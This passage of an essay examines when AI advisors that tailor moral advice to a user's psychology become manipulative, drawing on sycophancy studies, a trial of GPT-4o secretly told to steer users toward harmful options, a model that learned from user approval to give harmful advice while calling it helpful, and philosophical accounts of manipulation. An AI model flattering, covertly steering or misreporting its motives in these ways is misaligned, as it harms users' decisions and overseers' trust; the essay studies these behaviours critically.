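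People who received flattering advice were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who received the more critical advice, by 28% and 21% in the two imagined cases and 10% for real conflicts. They were also more convinced they had been in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% respectively. It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants believed a person had written it.

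The smaller effect on real conflicts is the better guide to everyday use, because people know more about their own quarrels than they can learn from any reply. But every group received advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Participants reported what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they apologised.

The effect may have occurred because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, a difference that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper. Similarly, an assistant that told Helen she had done everything a daughter could might never ask what her father wants.

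Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. If a developer trains a chatbot on these reactions or tries to bring users back, advice that makes people less willing to apologise will look like an improvement.

### Does memory make models more sycophantic?

A profile may help a model guess what its user wants to hear. Jain and colleagues tested this by having five models write personal advice with and without the records of their 38 students. Another model judged whether the advice was overly agreeable. When the records were condensed into a short memory profile, sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic when it received the full conversations, but not when it received the profile.

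Some of this increase in sycophancy did not depend on knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout was also 15% more sycophantic after a long invented conversation that revealed nothing about the student, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9% more so. A long or chatty conversation alone may make a model more agreeable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these explanations better, but with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular user, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. So the models were responding to what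 the profile revealed about the writer.

The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Developers could therefore reduce the problem without deleting the profile, by changing when and where they give it to the model.

The profile increased inappropriate agreement by almost exactly the same amount for high-stakes messages as for medium-stakes ones. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases where the person seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% where the person seemed open to it.

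These are the most direct signs that models tailor their verdicts to the user without being told to. The models weren't exploiting a weakness, though, because they weren't steering anyone towards a conclusion of their own. The size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain, since the messages were written to provoke it and real memories are messier than a neat paragraph.

Results from simulated users can be misleading in other ways. In *Ψ-Bench*, models given a simulated person's profile scored 18% higher on persuasion, and adding a separate model that inferred the profile from the conversation also helped. But the same language model played the person and judged whether she had been persuaded. In the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested real people, personal information added far less.

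### Chatbots with orders to manipulate

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what a chatbot can do to real people when it is told to exploit them. They randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was meant to serve the user's interests. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and was told to consider the weak points of the user's personality. The third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

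Each participant worked through imaginary situations that were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or emotional, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation offered four options, one good and three harmful. In the emotional cases, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

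In the emotional cases, participants switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the manipulative chatbot and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial cases, they switched about 60% of the time with either manipulative version. The paper gives two figures for the neutral version, 35.8% and 28.3%, but the gap is large either way. The list of techniques made no significant difference to how often participants switched.

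The trial can't show whether knowing someone's weaknesses makes manipulation work better, because all three versions of the chatbot, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores. The difference between them came from the goal. Exploiting pain was also not the main method. In the emotional cases, the chatbot with the list of techniques tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies and guilty in 5%.

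People with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option in the financial cases. This is a hint that some users are easier targets, but self-esteem was one of several traits the researchers examined. They also excluded anyone with a reported mental or physical health condition, for good ethical reasons, so we can learn little from the trial about people in Helen's state. Since the problems were imaginary, participants lost nothing by following bad advice.

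Most participants did not notice the manipulation. In the emotional cases, 86% found the manipulative chatbot helpful, about the same share as for the neutral one, and only 8% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. Participants were more suspicious in the financial cases, where 29% of those who used the version with the list of techniques mentioned such signs.

A company would not need special training methods to build such a chatbot, because Sabour and colleagues created theirs by changing its instructions. The harmful options in their financial cases included an overpriced product and a cheap one with a costly subscription, and a seller could profit from either. If the makers of Helen's assistant earned a commission from a chain of care homes, they could make it favour that chain by adding one hidden sentence to its instructions. Helen would see only sympathetic advice that mentioned one of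 the chain's homes.

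## When is a tailored argument manipulative?

If the makers of Helen's assistant secretly told it to favour one chain of care homes, most people would say it was manipulating her. They would probably hesitate to say the same of the argument about the stairs, which plays on her guilt but contains no false claims.

One common way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion is by deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, writes that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation deceives them. By this test, the argument about the stairs is persuasion unless the assistant misled Helen about why it mentioned her mother. But people also manipulate each other without deception, for instance by sulking or making someone feel guilty.

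Philosophers have not agreed on a better test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, which leaves open whether everything in between is manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter reviewing earlier attempts at a definition, raises the suspicion that no definition will work. Four of these attempts are still useful for judging tailored advice, because each identifies a different feature that makes influence manipulative.

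### What makes influence manipulative

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an attempt to influence someone's choice is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" her capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a road sign warning of deer clearly is not, and a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages falls somewhere in between. Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open because some questions call for more thought than others.

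One of his examples is a father who urges his grown-up child to visit, saying that he "raised you for all those years" and may not live much longer. The father is giving a reason but also applying pressure. The argument about the stairs combines the two as well. Helen can check whether the stairs are dangerous, but guilt may lead her to decide before she has thought about a stairgate or a night carer.

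Robert Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions are like levers, and that to manipulate someone is to try to move one of them away from its ideal setting. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and she attends to the relevant ones, her desires follow what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to what is important in it. In one of his cases, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill of possible layoffs at work so that she will be too anxious to resist him. This is manipulative even if her anxiety about work is reasonable, because it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit.

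Noggle means the ideal settings as the speaker sees them. He compares manipulation to lying, since a person who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. On this view, a sincere racist who stirs up other people's fears is not manipulating them, though Noggle thinks the racist may be doing something worse. An emotional appeal can also be innocent. If a speaker vividly describes starving children so that his listener will give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, Noggle calls this moral persuasion.

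The argument about the stairs is therefore manipulative if the assistant "thinks" that Helen did nothing wrong on the night her mother fell and mentions the fall only because it hurts her. But if the assistant takes the fall to be good evidence of a danger she has avoided thinking about, it is giving her counsel, even if it does so cruelly.

A third view makes secrecy essential to manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. This explains why profiling seems sinister. A customer who notices that a salesman is flattering her can discount the flattery.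 Helen would see that the assistant had mentioned her mother, but she might never learn that it had picked that memory out of months of conversation for its likely effect on her.

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that people can know exactly what is being done to them and still be manipulated. *(Online) Manipulation* describes a woman who works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

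Klenk has a second objection that doesn't rely on such examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a customer who sees through a salesman's trick prevents the manipulation, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a less observant customer. The obvious remedy would then be to teach the public to be more alert, which Klenk thinks puts the burden on the wrong people. Klenk accepts that requiring only an attempt to hide the influence would meet the objection, but points out that Susser and colleagues require the attempt to succeed.

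Klenk proposes that a speaker acts manipulatively if she wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses her method without caring whether it will show him any reasons there may be for doing so. This can be true even if she plans the method very carefully. Klenk does not treat manipulation in this sense as wrong by definition, since parents often steer small children without giving them reasons and are usually right to do so.

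### Helen's assistant under the four tests

The table shows how these four tests apply to the arguments Helen's assistant might use. In every row but the last, the assistant has already concluded that her father should move, and it doesn't tell her why it chose its words. In the last row, it recommends nothing and only warns her that guilt may be affecting her judgement.

| What the assistant uses | Does it leave too little room for reflection? | Does it lead her away from what the speaker thinks ideal? | Does it covertly exploit a weakness? | Is the speaker indifferent to showing her reasons? |
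|---|---|---|---|---|
| The father's wandering, the night staff, the fees | No | No, if the assistant thinks these facts matter | No | No, if it chose them to inform her |
| What she knows about memory and the locks | No | No, if it believes the explanation | No | No, if it chose it to inform her |
| Her loyalty to her family | Probably not | Only if it thinks loyalty is beside the point | Probably not | Depends on why it chose loyalty |
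| What other Catholic families do | A little | Only if it thinks their example is beside the point | Perhaps, if she fears her parish's disapproval | Depends on why it chose their example |
| Her conscientiousness | Partly | Probably | Perhaps | Probably |
| Her guilt about her mother | Largely | Yes, if it thinks she is blameless | Yes, unless she sees what it is doing | Yes, if it chose guilt for its force |
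| A warning about her guilt | No | No | No | No |

The argument from guilt does worst on all four tests, but three of them depend on facts outside the text of the conversation. A transcript would show that the assistant mentioned the death of Helen's mother, but not whether it thought Helen was blameless, whether she understood what it was doing, or why it chose that memory.

Conscientiousness is a harder case for the view that manipulation exploits weaknesses, because it is normally a strength. But telling Helen that she has never been someone who leaves things to chance may make her want to decide this week, before she has visited more than one home. Almost any trait can become a weakness if someone else can predict what it will make a person do. A rule that only banned exploiting specific weaknesses, such as grief and loneliness, would miss cases like this.

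The warning passes every test even though it uses the same painful memory as the argument about the stairs. Noggle argues more generally that no list of inherently manipulative methods can be right, because the same method can mislead one person and help another see clearly.

### Good arguments used for their effect

The hardest case is a sound argument that the assistant chooses only because Helen will accept it. Suppose Helen does owe her father loyalty, sitting with him every afternoon would honour it, and she has all the time she wants to think this over. It seems odd to call the appeal to loyalty manipulative, since she has received a good reason and can assess it.

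*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues against the widespread view that manipulators must bypass or subvert people's rational capacities. In one of its counterexamples, as retold in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she has worked out that these are most likely to win her the election. She doesn't care whether the arguments are true.

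*Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft by Gorin, gives a grimmer example. Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and shows them to him. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin thinks James plainly manipulated Jacques, even though Jacques reasoned well throughout.

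That example may prove less than it seems to, because James wants his cousin dead, which would be appalling whether or not we called his method manipulative. A milder case in the same draft avoids this problem. After a poor performance review, Carlos tells his boss at a party that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said the same if he had thought her incompetent, because all he wants is her goodwill. The compliment is true, but she is wrong about why he gave it.

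Helen's assistant could arrive at the appeal to loyalty in two ways. It could discard every argument it judged weak or irrelevant, then choose whichever of the rest she was most likely to accept. Or it could search for whatever would persuade her and happen to find a sound argument. She would read the same words either way, but in the second case the assistant would have used a bad argument if one had seemed more likely to persuade her, just as Carlos would have praised a bad reorganisation.

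Only the second assistant is manipulating Helen by Klenk's test, and neither is by Sunstein's, because she can reflect on the argument equally well however the assistant found it. Both answers have merit. Helen got a good reason on this occasion and lost nothing. But the difference between the assistants is decisive for whether she should rely on one again, because the second will mislead her as soon as a misleading argument is more effective.

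The first assistant could still wrong her by what it leaves out. Gorin describes a medical researcher who truthfully tells terminally ill patients that a new drug extends life twice as long as their current one but often has serious side effects. The patients reason perfectly well from what he tells them, but he doesn't mention that the new drug would give them two months instead of one, and many people would prefer one comfortable month.

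An advisor can do something similar with better motives. Suppose a resident of the care home died after a fall two years ago, and the assistant has good grounds for thinking the accident is weak evidence about how safe the home is. It also knows that Helen, after what happened to her mother, would think about nothing else, so it doesn't mention the accident. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, the philosopher Hugh Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". The speaker gives honest reasons for a conclusion he believes is justified, but holds back a fact because he fears it would mislead the listener, who has no strong reason to expect the omission.

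This is psychological tailoring by omission, since the assistant left out the accident only because of Helen's profile and would have told a calmer customer about it. Helen could complain that she should have been the one to decide which facts she could cope with. The assistant could avoid this complaint by telling her about the accident and explaining why it thinks the accident matters little. Spending longer on that explanation for her than for most people would also be tailoring, but for understanding.

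### Arguing from beliefs the speaker does not share

The best defence of tailoring is that speakers have always done it, and if it were manipulation, every competent teacher and barrister would be manipulating people. Aristotle taught it as a skill in his *Rhetoric* in the fourth century BC. He held that a speaker persuades through his own character, the audience's emotions and the argument itself, and he described how the young, the old, the rich and the powerful tend to think and feel so that a speaker could suit his words to them.

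But Aristotle also thought there were limits. He said that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity was like bending a ruler before using it, and that a speaker should be able to argue both sides of a question but must not persuade people of what is wrong. The speakers he had in mind usually addressed a crowd, often with an opponent waiting to reply. Helen is reading an argument written for her alone, and nobody else will see it and object.

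The American political philosopher John Rawls defended a form of tailoring and set clearer conditions for it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he argued that citizens with different religions and philosophies should normally debate politics using reasons they could all accept. But he also allowed "reasoning from conjecture", in which a speaker argues from what he supposes the other person believes, without believing it himself. A secular citizen might try to show a devout neighbour that her own faith gives her grounds to support religious freedom. Rawls required such arguments to be sincere and not manipulative, so the speaker must explain what he is doing and say that he does not assert the premises.

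Micah Schwartzman, a legal scholar, defended and developed this idea in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012). A speaker can argue sincerely from premises he thinks false, because he doesn't assert them. He asserts only that they support the conclusion, which he can sincerely believe, and he is open about this. He would be insincere if he didn't believe that the conclusion followed, or if he rejected the conclusion himself.

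Another objection is that the speaker is using someone's deepest beliefs to get what he wants. Disclosure again mostly answers this. A listener who knows that the speaker doesn't share her faith won't mistake him for a fellow believer, and she can judge better than he can whether her faith supports the conclusion. A further objection is that outsiders often misunderstand the beliefs they argue from. Calling the argument a conjecture also helps with this, because it invites her to correct him.

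An AI moral advisor could easily meet Rawls's conditions. Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed system would do so almost automatically, because it always says what follows "if these are your principles". Helen's assistant could say, "I'm not claiming that the Church is right about this. But you've told me that your faith matters to you, and I think it leaves you free to choose a home for your father. Tell me if I've misunderstood it." This keeps the religious argument without suggesting that the assistant is a fellow Catholic.

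The defence doesn't cover Helen's guilt, however, because it applies only to beliefs and values, which can serve as premises. If the assistant told her, "I'm mentioning your mother because you feel guilty and this will move you", it would be admitting the fault without correcting it. Klenk's marketing expert, who understood the advertisements and was moved by them anyway, also suggests that disclosure doesn't always protect people.

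Rawls was also thinking of citizens who want to live together on fair terms despite their differences. Someone who uses conjecture shows the listener that her beliefs allow her to accept those terms, and otherwise leaves her free to live by her beliefs as she sees fit. An advisor that tells Helen what her faith implies about her father goes much further into her life.

Disclosure may also make a tailored argument less persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot that told participants it was drawing on their backgrounds persuaded them less than the neutral version did. If an argument works only while the listener doesn't know why she is hearing it, something besides its reasons was probably helping to persuade her. But people may also find it irritating when a chatbot announces that it has adapted to them.

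### Can good reasons be disrespectful?

Even an open and honest argument may fail to respect the person who hears it. George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, although philosophers usually treat it as the model of respectful influence. A speaker may offer reasons because he doubts that the listener will find or weigh them properly by herself, and he may convey that doubt to her. If he speaks too soon, he also takes away her chance to work the matter out on her own.

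Suppose Helen asks only what the care home would cost. The assistant's records show that she tends to put off painful decisions, so it answers the question and adds four excellent reasons to move her father, in the order most likely to convince her. This might not count as manipulation under any of the four tests. But Helen hadn't asked what she should do, and she may have wanted to think about the fees first.

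Whether the user has asked for advice matters a great deal. Someone who consults an AI moral advisor has usually invited it to give reasons, so Tsai's argument is weaker against the advisor than against a relative who keeps offering unsolicited opinions. But a person who asks whether an option is wrong hasn't necessarily asked the advisor to keep arguing until she gives it up.

Psychological tailoring can make the disrespect worse, because it suggests that the plain reasons would not have been enough for Helen. She might reasonably feel this if she discovered that the assistant had prepared a special version for "anxious, conscientious, recently bereaved" users. But an advisor that ignored her bereavement might seem callous. Such mild paternalism is also sometimes justified. If her father had gone out into the snow the night before, few people would blame the assistant for pressing the point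 without waiting for her to ask.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Noggle's account requires a speaker with intentions and with views about what the listener should believe, want and feel. It is unclear whether a chatbot has any of these. In a survey of the field, Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether manipulation has to be intentional.

If a company adds a hidden instruction to favour one chain of homes, the company is manipulating Helen through the chatbot. Cases in which nobody intended to manipulate anyone are more difficult. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model that had learned from users' approval gave harmful advice to the few simulated users who rewarded such advice, though no one had told it to look for them.

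Noggle gives two reasons for defining manipulation by the speaker's intention, and both are weaker when the speaker is a chatbot. The first is that manipulation parallels lying. The second is that speakers can always tell whether they are manipulating someone, so it makes sense to tell them not to. But a chatbot's account of its own purposes may be unreliable. The model that Williams and colleagues trained usually described its harmful advice as good for the user. Taken at face value, those descriptions would make it a sincere adviser with mistaken views and not a manipulator by Noggle's definition, though few people would find that reassuring.

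In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk judges whether influence is manipulative by its function rather than by the speaker's intention. The function is the purpose that explains why the influence takes the form it does. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designer intended. Software that recommends videos can likewise have the function of keeping people watching. Klenk considers its influence manipulative simply because the way it selects videos doesn't depend on whether it gives viewers a reason to watch them.

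Chatbots can also adopt a persuasive manner that nobody chose. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, gave three older language models posts from the Reddit forum r/changemyview and told them only that they had one chance to change the writer's view. Nearly all the replies expressed trust, with phrases such as "I understand your perspective". In human comments that had changed the writer's mind, trust was the second least common of the nine social signals studied. The models also tended to match the social signals in the original post, and GPT-3.5 did so more strongly than the successful human commenters did.

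The study shows that chatbots need no instructions on how to persuade, though it doesn't show that they try to persuade people unprompted, because these models had been told to. Dönmez and Falenska attribute the pattern to training on human preferences. If they are right, the model would have assured Helen that it understood her perspective whatever she had written, so its assurance has little to do with whether it did.

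Klenk's test may count too many chatbot answers as manipulative. Developers train nearly all chatbots partly on what people like, so one could say that none of their answers is designed purely to reveal reasons. But developers also reward accuracy, and that may shape a chatbot's explanation of how dementia affects memory more than people's preferences do. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly. He suggests comparing the method a system used with the one it would have used if it had aimed to reveal reasons.

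For Helen's assistant, this would mean writing a second answer meant only to set out what bears on the decision, and comparing it with the first. The night-time wandering would surely appear in both, and the dangerous stairs probably would too, but the line about being asleep a second time would appear only in the first. The comparison gives a clear result here because nearly everyone can agree on which facts are relevant. It would be less useful for deciding whether an appeal to loyalty belonged in the second answer, since people disagree about how much loyalty matters.

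*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies an AI system's influence by the means it uses. A rationally persuasive system relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, while a manipulative one exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. We can apply this distinction without deciding whether the system has a mind. The paper also identifies kinds of possible harm, including economic, physical, psychological, political, privacy and autonomy harms, and lists mechanisms that can contribute to them. Personalisation is one of these mechanisms, along with building rapport and seeming human.

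El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harms caused by the outcome of persuasion, such as a bad purchase, from harms caused by the process. They argue that existing safeguards focus too much on outcomes. Suppose the argument about the stairs frightens Helen into choosing a home, and the home turns out to be excellent. The outcome hasn't harmed her, but she may still resent how the assistant persuaded her, and she is no better prepared for the next decision about her father.

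Outcomes are easier to measure, and the trial by Sabour and colleagues mostly relied on them, counting how often people switched to a harmful option. But a bad outcome doesn't define manipulation, because honest advice sometimes leads people to choose badly and a guilt trip sometimes leads them to choose well. Outcomes can still help researchers decide what to investigate. For example, if users who mention a recent death keep ending up in the most expensive homes, researchers should find out why.

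Judging an argument by its means also has a weakness, as Noggle's objection to lists shows. An automatic check for emotional language would flag the argument about the stairs, but it might also flag the warning about guilt and miss the appeal to loyalty that the assistant chose purely for its effect. To tell these apart, we have to know what the system was selecting for when it produced them. We would have to guess at a human advisor's motives, but with a chatbot we can at least change one fact in Helen's profile, keep her father's situation the same, and see whether it gives her different reasons.

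## Why might tailoring do more harm in ethics than on questions of fact?

Suppose Helen's assistant has convinced her that her father should move, without manipulating her by any definition. Her agreement is still no sign that moving him is right if an argument for keeping him at home would have convinced her just as easily. Tailoring can cause this problem on any subject, including whether new locks will keep her father indoors. But moral mistakes may be harder to notice than factual ones, and how a person came to hold a view may matter more when the view is a moral one.

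### What being convinced tells a person

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much Helen can learn from finding herself convinced:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(convinced if the claim is right) / P(convinced if the claim is wrong)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is right before Helen hears the argument, and the posterior odds are the odds after it has convinced her. Readers who doubt that moral claims can be right or wrong can take "right" to mean what she would accept after full and unhurried thought.

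Suppose that half of an advisor's claims are right, and that its untailored arguments convince Helen of 60% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones. When an argument convinces her, the odds that its claim is right rise from 1 to 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, which is a probability of 67%.

Now suppose the advisor discovers that Helen responds to guilt and starts tailoring its arguments to win her acceptance. It convinces her of 80% of the right claims, but also of 70% of the wrong ones. The odds that a claim she accepts is right fall to 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, which is a probability of 53%. Helen feels at least as sure as before, but her conviction is now very weak evidence that the claim is right.

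Tailoring for understanding might instead raise the first figure to 80% and leave the second at 30%, because a clearer explanation also makes the flaws in a bad argument easier to see. The odds would then be about 2.67 to 1 and the probability 73%. This is an assumption, and a clear explanation can sometimes make a bad argument sound better than it is.

One might reply that a good advisor should be as persuasive as it can be, because most of what it says is right. The table shows how often Helen would respond correctly, either by accepting a right claim or by not accepting a wrong one.

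| How the advisor argues | Correct responses per 1,000 claims if 500 are right | Correct responses per 1,000 claims if 900 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments | 650 | 610 |
| Tailored for acceptance | 550 | 750 |
| Tailored for understanding | 750 | 790 |

The reply is correct but incomplete. With these numbers, tailoring for acceptance gains 20 percentage points on right claims and loses 40 on wrong ones, so it does more good than harm if the advisor is right more than two thirds of the time. Tailoring for understanding does better on both right and wrong claims, and it never does worse than ordinary arguments, however unreliable the advisor is. Anyone defending tailoring for acceptance therefore has to know how reliable the advisor is.

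Nobody has measured these probabilities for tailored moral arguments. For untailored advice, the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues gives a discouraging hint. When ChatGPT gave a bare verdict, 77% of participants agreed with it, whichever of two contradictory verdicts it gave. Their agreement therefore didn't indicate which verdict was right.

### Methods that work for either side

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar contrast in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, under ideal conditions, the side that is right will have better evidence and arguments. Rhetoric, moving documentaries and violence are symmetric, since they work equally well for anyone who is good at them. With a perfectly symmetric method, the two probabilities in the formula are equal, so being convinced gives Helen no evidence about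 whether the conclusion is true.

Alexander admits that debate is slow and annoying and works only on people willing to take part. He would still use symmetric methods when his opponents do, but he thinks anyone who relies on them can win only "by coincidence".

The appeal to Helen's conscientiousness could support either decision about her father almost equally well. This is the main reason to expect that tailoring arguments to users' psychology to win their acceptance will make them more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

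However, a tailored argument can still be honest debate under Alexander's distinction. His closest real example of honest debate is cognitive therapy, which therapists tailor to each patient. A patient believes that everybody hates her, and her therapist suspects that this is false. They go through the evidence together, and she might agree to ask her boyfriend whether he hates her, after first predicting his answer. Occasionally the patient turns out to be right, and the therapist helps her with her social skills instead. The therapist uses the patient's insecurity to decide what to test, and the test can show that the therapist was wrong.

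Generic arguments, such as a stirring film about care homes, can also be symmetric. Alexander's later essay *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) considers a worse possibility, that an asymmetry might favour the wrong side. This could happen if the case for the wrong answer took one sentence to explain and the case for the right one took an hour. Being convinced by a short argument would then be evidence against its conclusion.

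### Mistakes that nothing corrects

If the assistant is wrong about the locks, Helen will find out when a neighbour brings her father home in his pyjamas. But no event has to reveal a mistake about what she owes him. He may settle into the home and she may start sleeping again even if she has wronged him.

Developers have the same difficulty. On questions of fact, they can have a chatbot argue for both right and wrong answers and count how often each kind convinces people, which gives them both probabilities in the formula. The company Maritaca AI limited its test of AI persuasion to matters of scientific consensus, because on most topics nobody can say objectively which side is correct. A developer who asked philosophers to grade a chatbot's moral arguments might only be training it to persuade philosophers.

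But many factual questions are just as hard to settle as moral ones. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a paper about relying on other people's moral judgement, mentions whether capital punishment deters crime and whether God exists. An assistant that tailored its arguments about either question could mislead someone for life.

Experience also bears on moral views more often than the argument assumes. The philosopher Sarah McGrath works from the hypothesis that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, and that the same obstacles can get in the way, according to David Phillips's (2020) review of her book *Moral Knowledge*. If she is right, Helen may learn something about what she owes her father from the look on his face when she leaves after a visit.

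Tailoring for acceptance is risky on any question that is hard to check, because nobody can show that the advisor is right often enough to justify it. That includes most moral questions and some factual ones, so there is no sharp line between ethics and fact. A good record on checkable questions wouldn't show that the advisor is reliable on moral ones, since a system that explains dementia accurately may still be a poor judge of what a daughter owes her father. This is not an argument against tailoring for understanding, which helped at every level of reliability in the example.

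### Values that approve of their own change

Suppose that over several months the assistant persuades Helen that family loyalty is only a sentimental habit. She moves her father, visits less and less, and feels better for it. If a researcher asks her whether the conversations did her good, she will probably say yes, because she now judges them by the values she took from them. If the assistant instead persuades her that her father can't open a certain lock, she can still find out that it was wrong when he opens it.

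By the same formula, Helen's approval is only weak evidence that her values changed for the better. Suppose 95% of people whose values improve later approve of the change, as do 90% of those whose values get worse. If the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, her approval raises the probability of improvement from 50% to only about 51%.

Careful reflection may not solve the problem either. Many moral philosophers use reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. According to another review of McGrath's book, *Moral Knowledge* (2021), McGrath considers this method both too demanding and too weak. One reason to find it weak is that Helen could make the rest of her beliefs fit a bad value as neatly as a good one.

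Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has worried for years that, in the long run, even an AI system sincerely trying to help might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Machine-learning systems often fail badly on inputs unlike those in their training data. Dai suspects that human values, similarly, may make sense only in a limited range of situations and give almost random answers outside it. An AI system trying to work out what somebody most wants could end up searching for situations where that person's values are unreliable.

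Dai also expects protecting people from manipulation to be harder than manipulating them. A system trying to change someone's values can easily check whether it has succeeded, but a system trying to protect her has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that protecting people may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and how to answer them well, and that this could take decades. He was still discussing the problem in 2026, in an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

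One reply to Dai is that people check arguments against their gut feelings. Someone whose theory implies that a massacre would bring about a golden age will usually recoil and reject the theory. Dai accepts that feeling and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can go wrong in the same direction. Tailoring could make that more likely, since an advisor might pair a plausible argument with whatever feeling supports it, as in the argument about the stairs.

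There is little evidence for anything so dramatic. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders in a 2026 study and found that the AI conversations had lost most of their effect on people's policy views five to ten months later. But those were single conversations, and Dai is concerned with much more capable systems that influence people over years.

A deeper objection is that everyone's values have already been shaped by outside influences. Helen got hers from her parents, priests and schoolteachers, and she approves of those values partly because they formed her. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. If those arguments work, protecting people's present values from change would also protect old mistakes. A man who has given up racist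 beliefs also approves of his own change, and he is right to do so. An interview from Forethought raises a related danger for AI itself, which is that people could lock in something mediocre if they reject every moral conclusion that strikes them as weird.

This objection is right that self-approval can't show whether a change was good or bad, so we have to look at how the change came about and ask whether Helen would have agreed beforehand to a conversation like this one. She might well accept an assistant that questioned her loyalty and let her defend it, as Lara and Deckers proposed, but refuse one that looked for whatever would weaken that loyalty.

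Upbringing also differs from tailoring because parents, teachers and friends contradict one another, which gives a child some chance to notice that they can't all be right. Someone who consults one assistant for years, and always gets the arguments that work on her, may hear far fewer competing views. Self-approving change is therefore a stronger argument against years of tailoring for acceptance than against a single answer about a care home.

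### Arguments that nobody else hears

When a newspaper prints a bad argument about care homes, a nurse or a bishop can write in to say what is wrong with it. Nobody will do that for the argument the assistant gives Helen, because only she sees it. If the assistant gives a different argument to each of a million users, a critic who reads a hundred of them may find each one reasonable and miss that anxious users keep hearing about accidents and devout users about duty.

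People have always taken private moral advice from priests, friends and therapists, and privacy has advantages. One of Alexander's conditions for a productive debate is that no audience is cheering either side on. Helen might admit to a chatbot that she is tired of her father, which she would never write to a newspaper, and she can still show the conversation to her brother. A chatbot differs from a priest mostly in scale. A bad priest misleads one parish, and the next may have a better one, but a fault in a popular assistant can affect all its users at once.

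However, a generic assistant has the same reach and may do more to make everyone think alike. Suppose 101 people consider a question independently, each with a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If all 101 instead follow the same argument from the same assistant, and that argument has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time. Real people are never fully independent, so the true loss would be smaller. It is still a serious objection to a ban on tailoring, since a ban would tend to give everyone the same argument.

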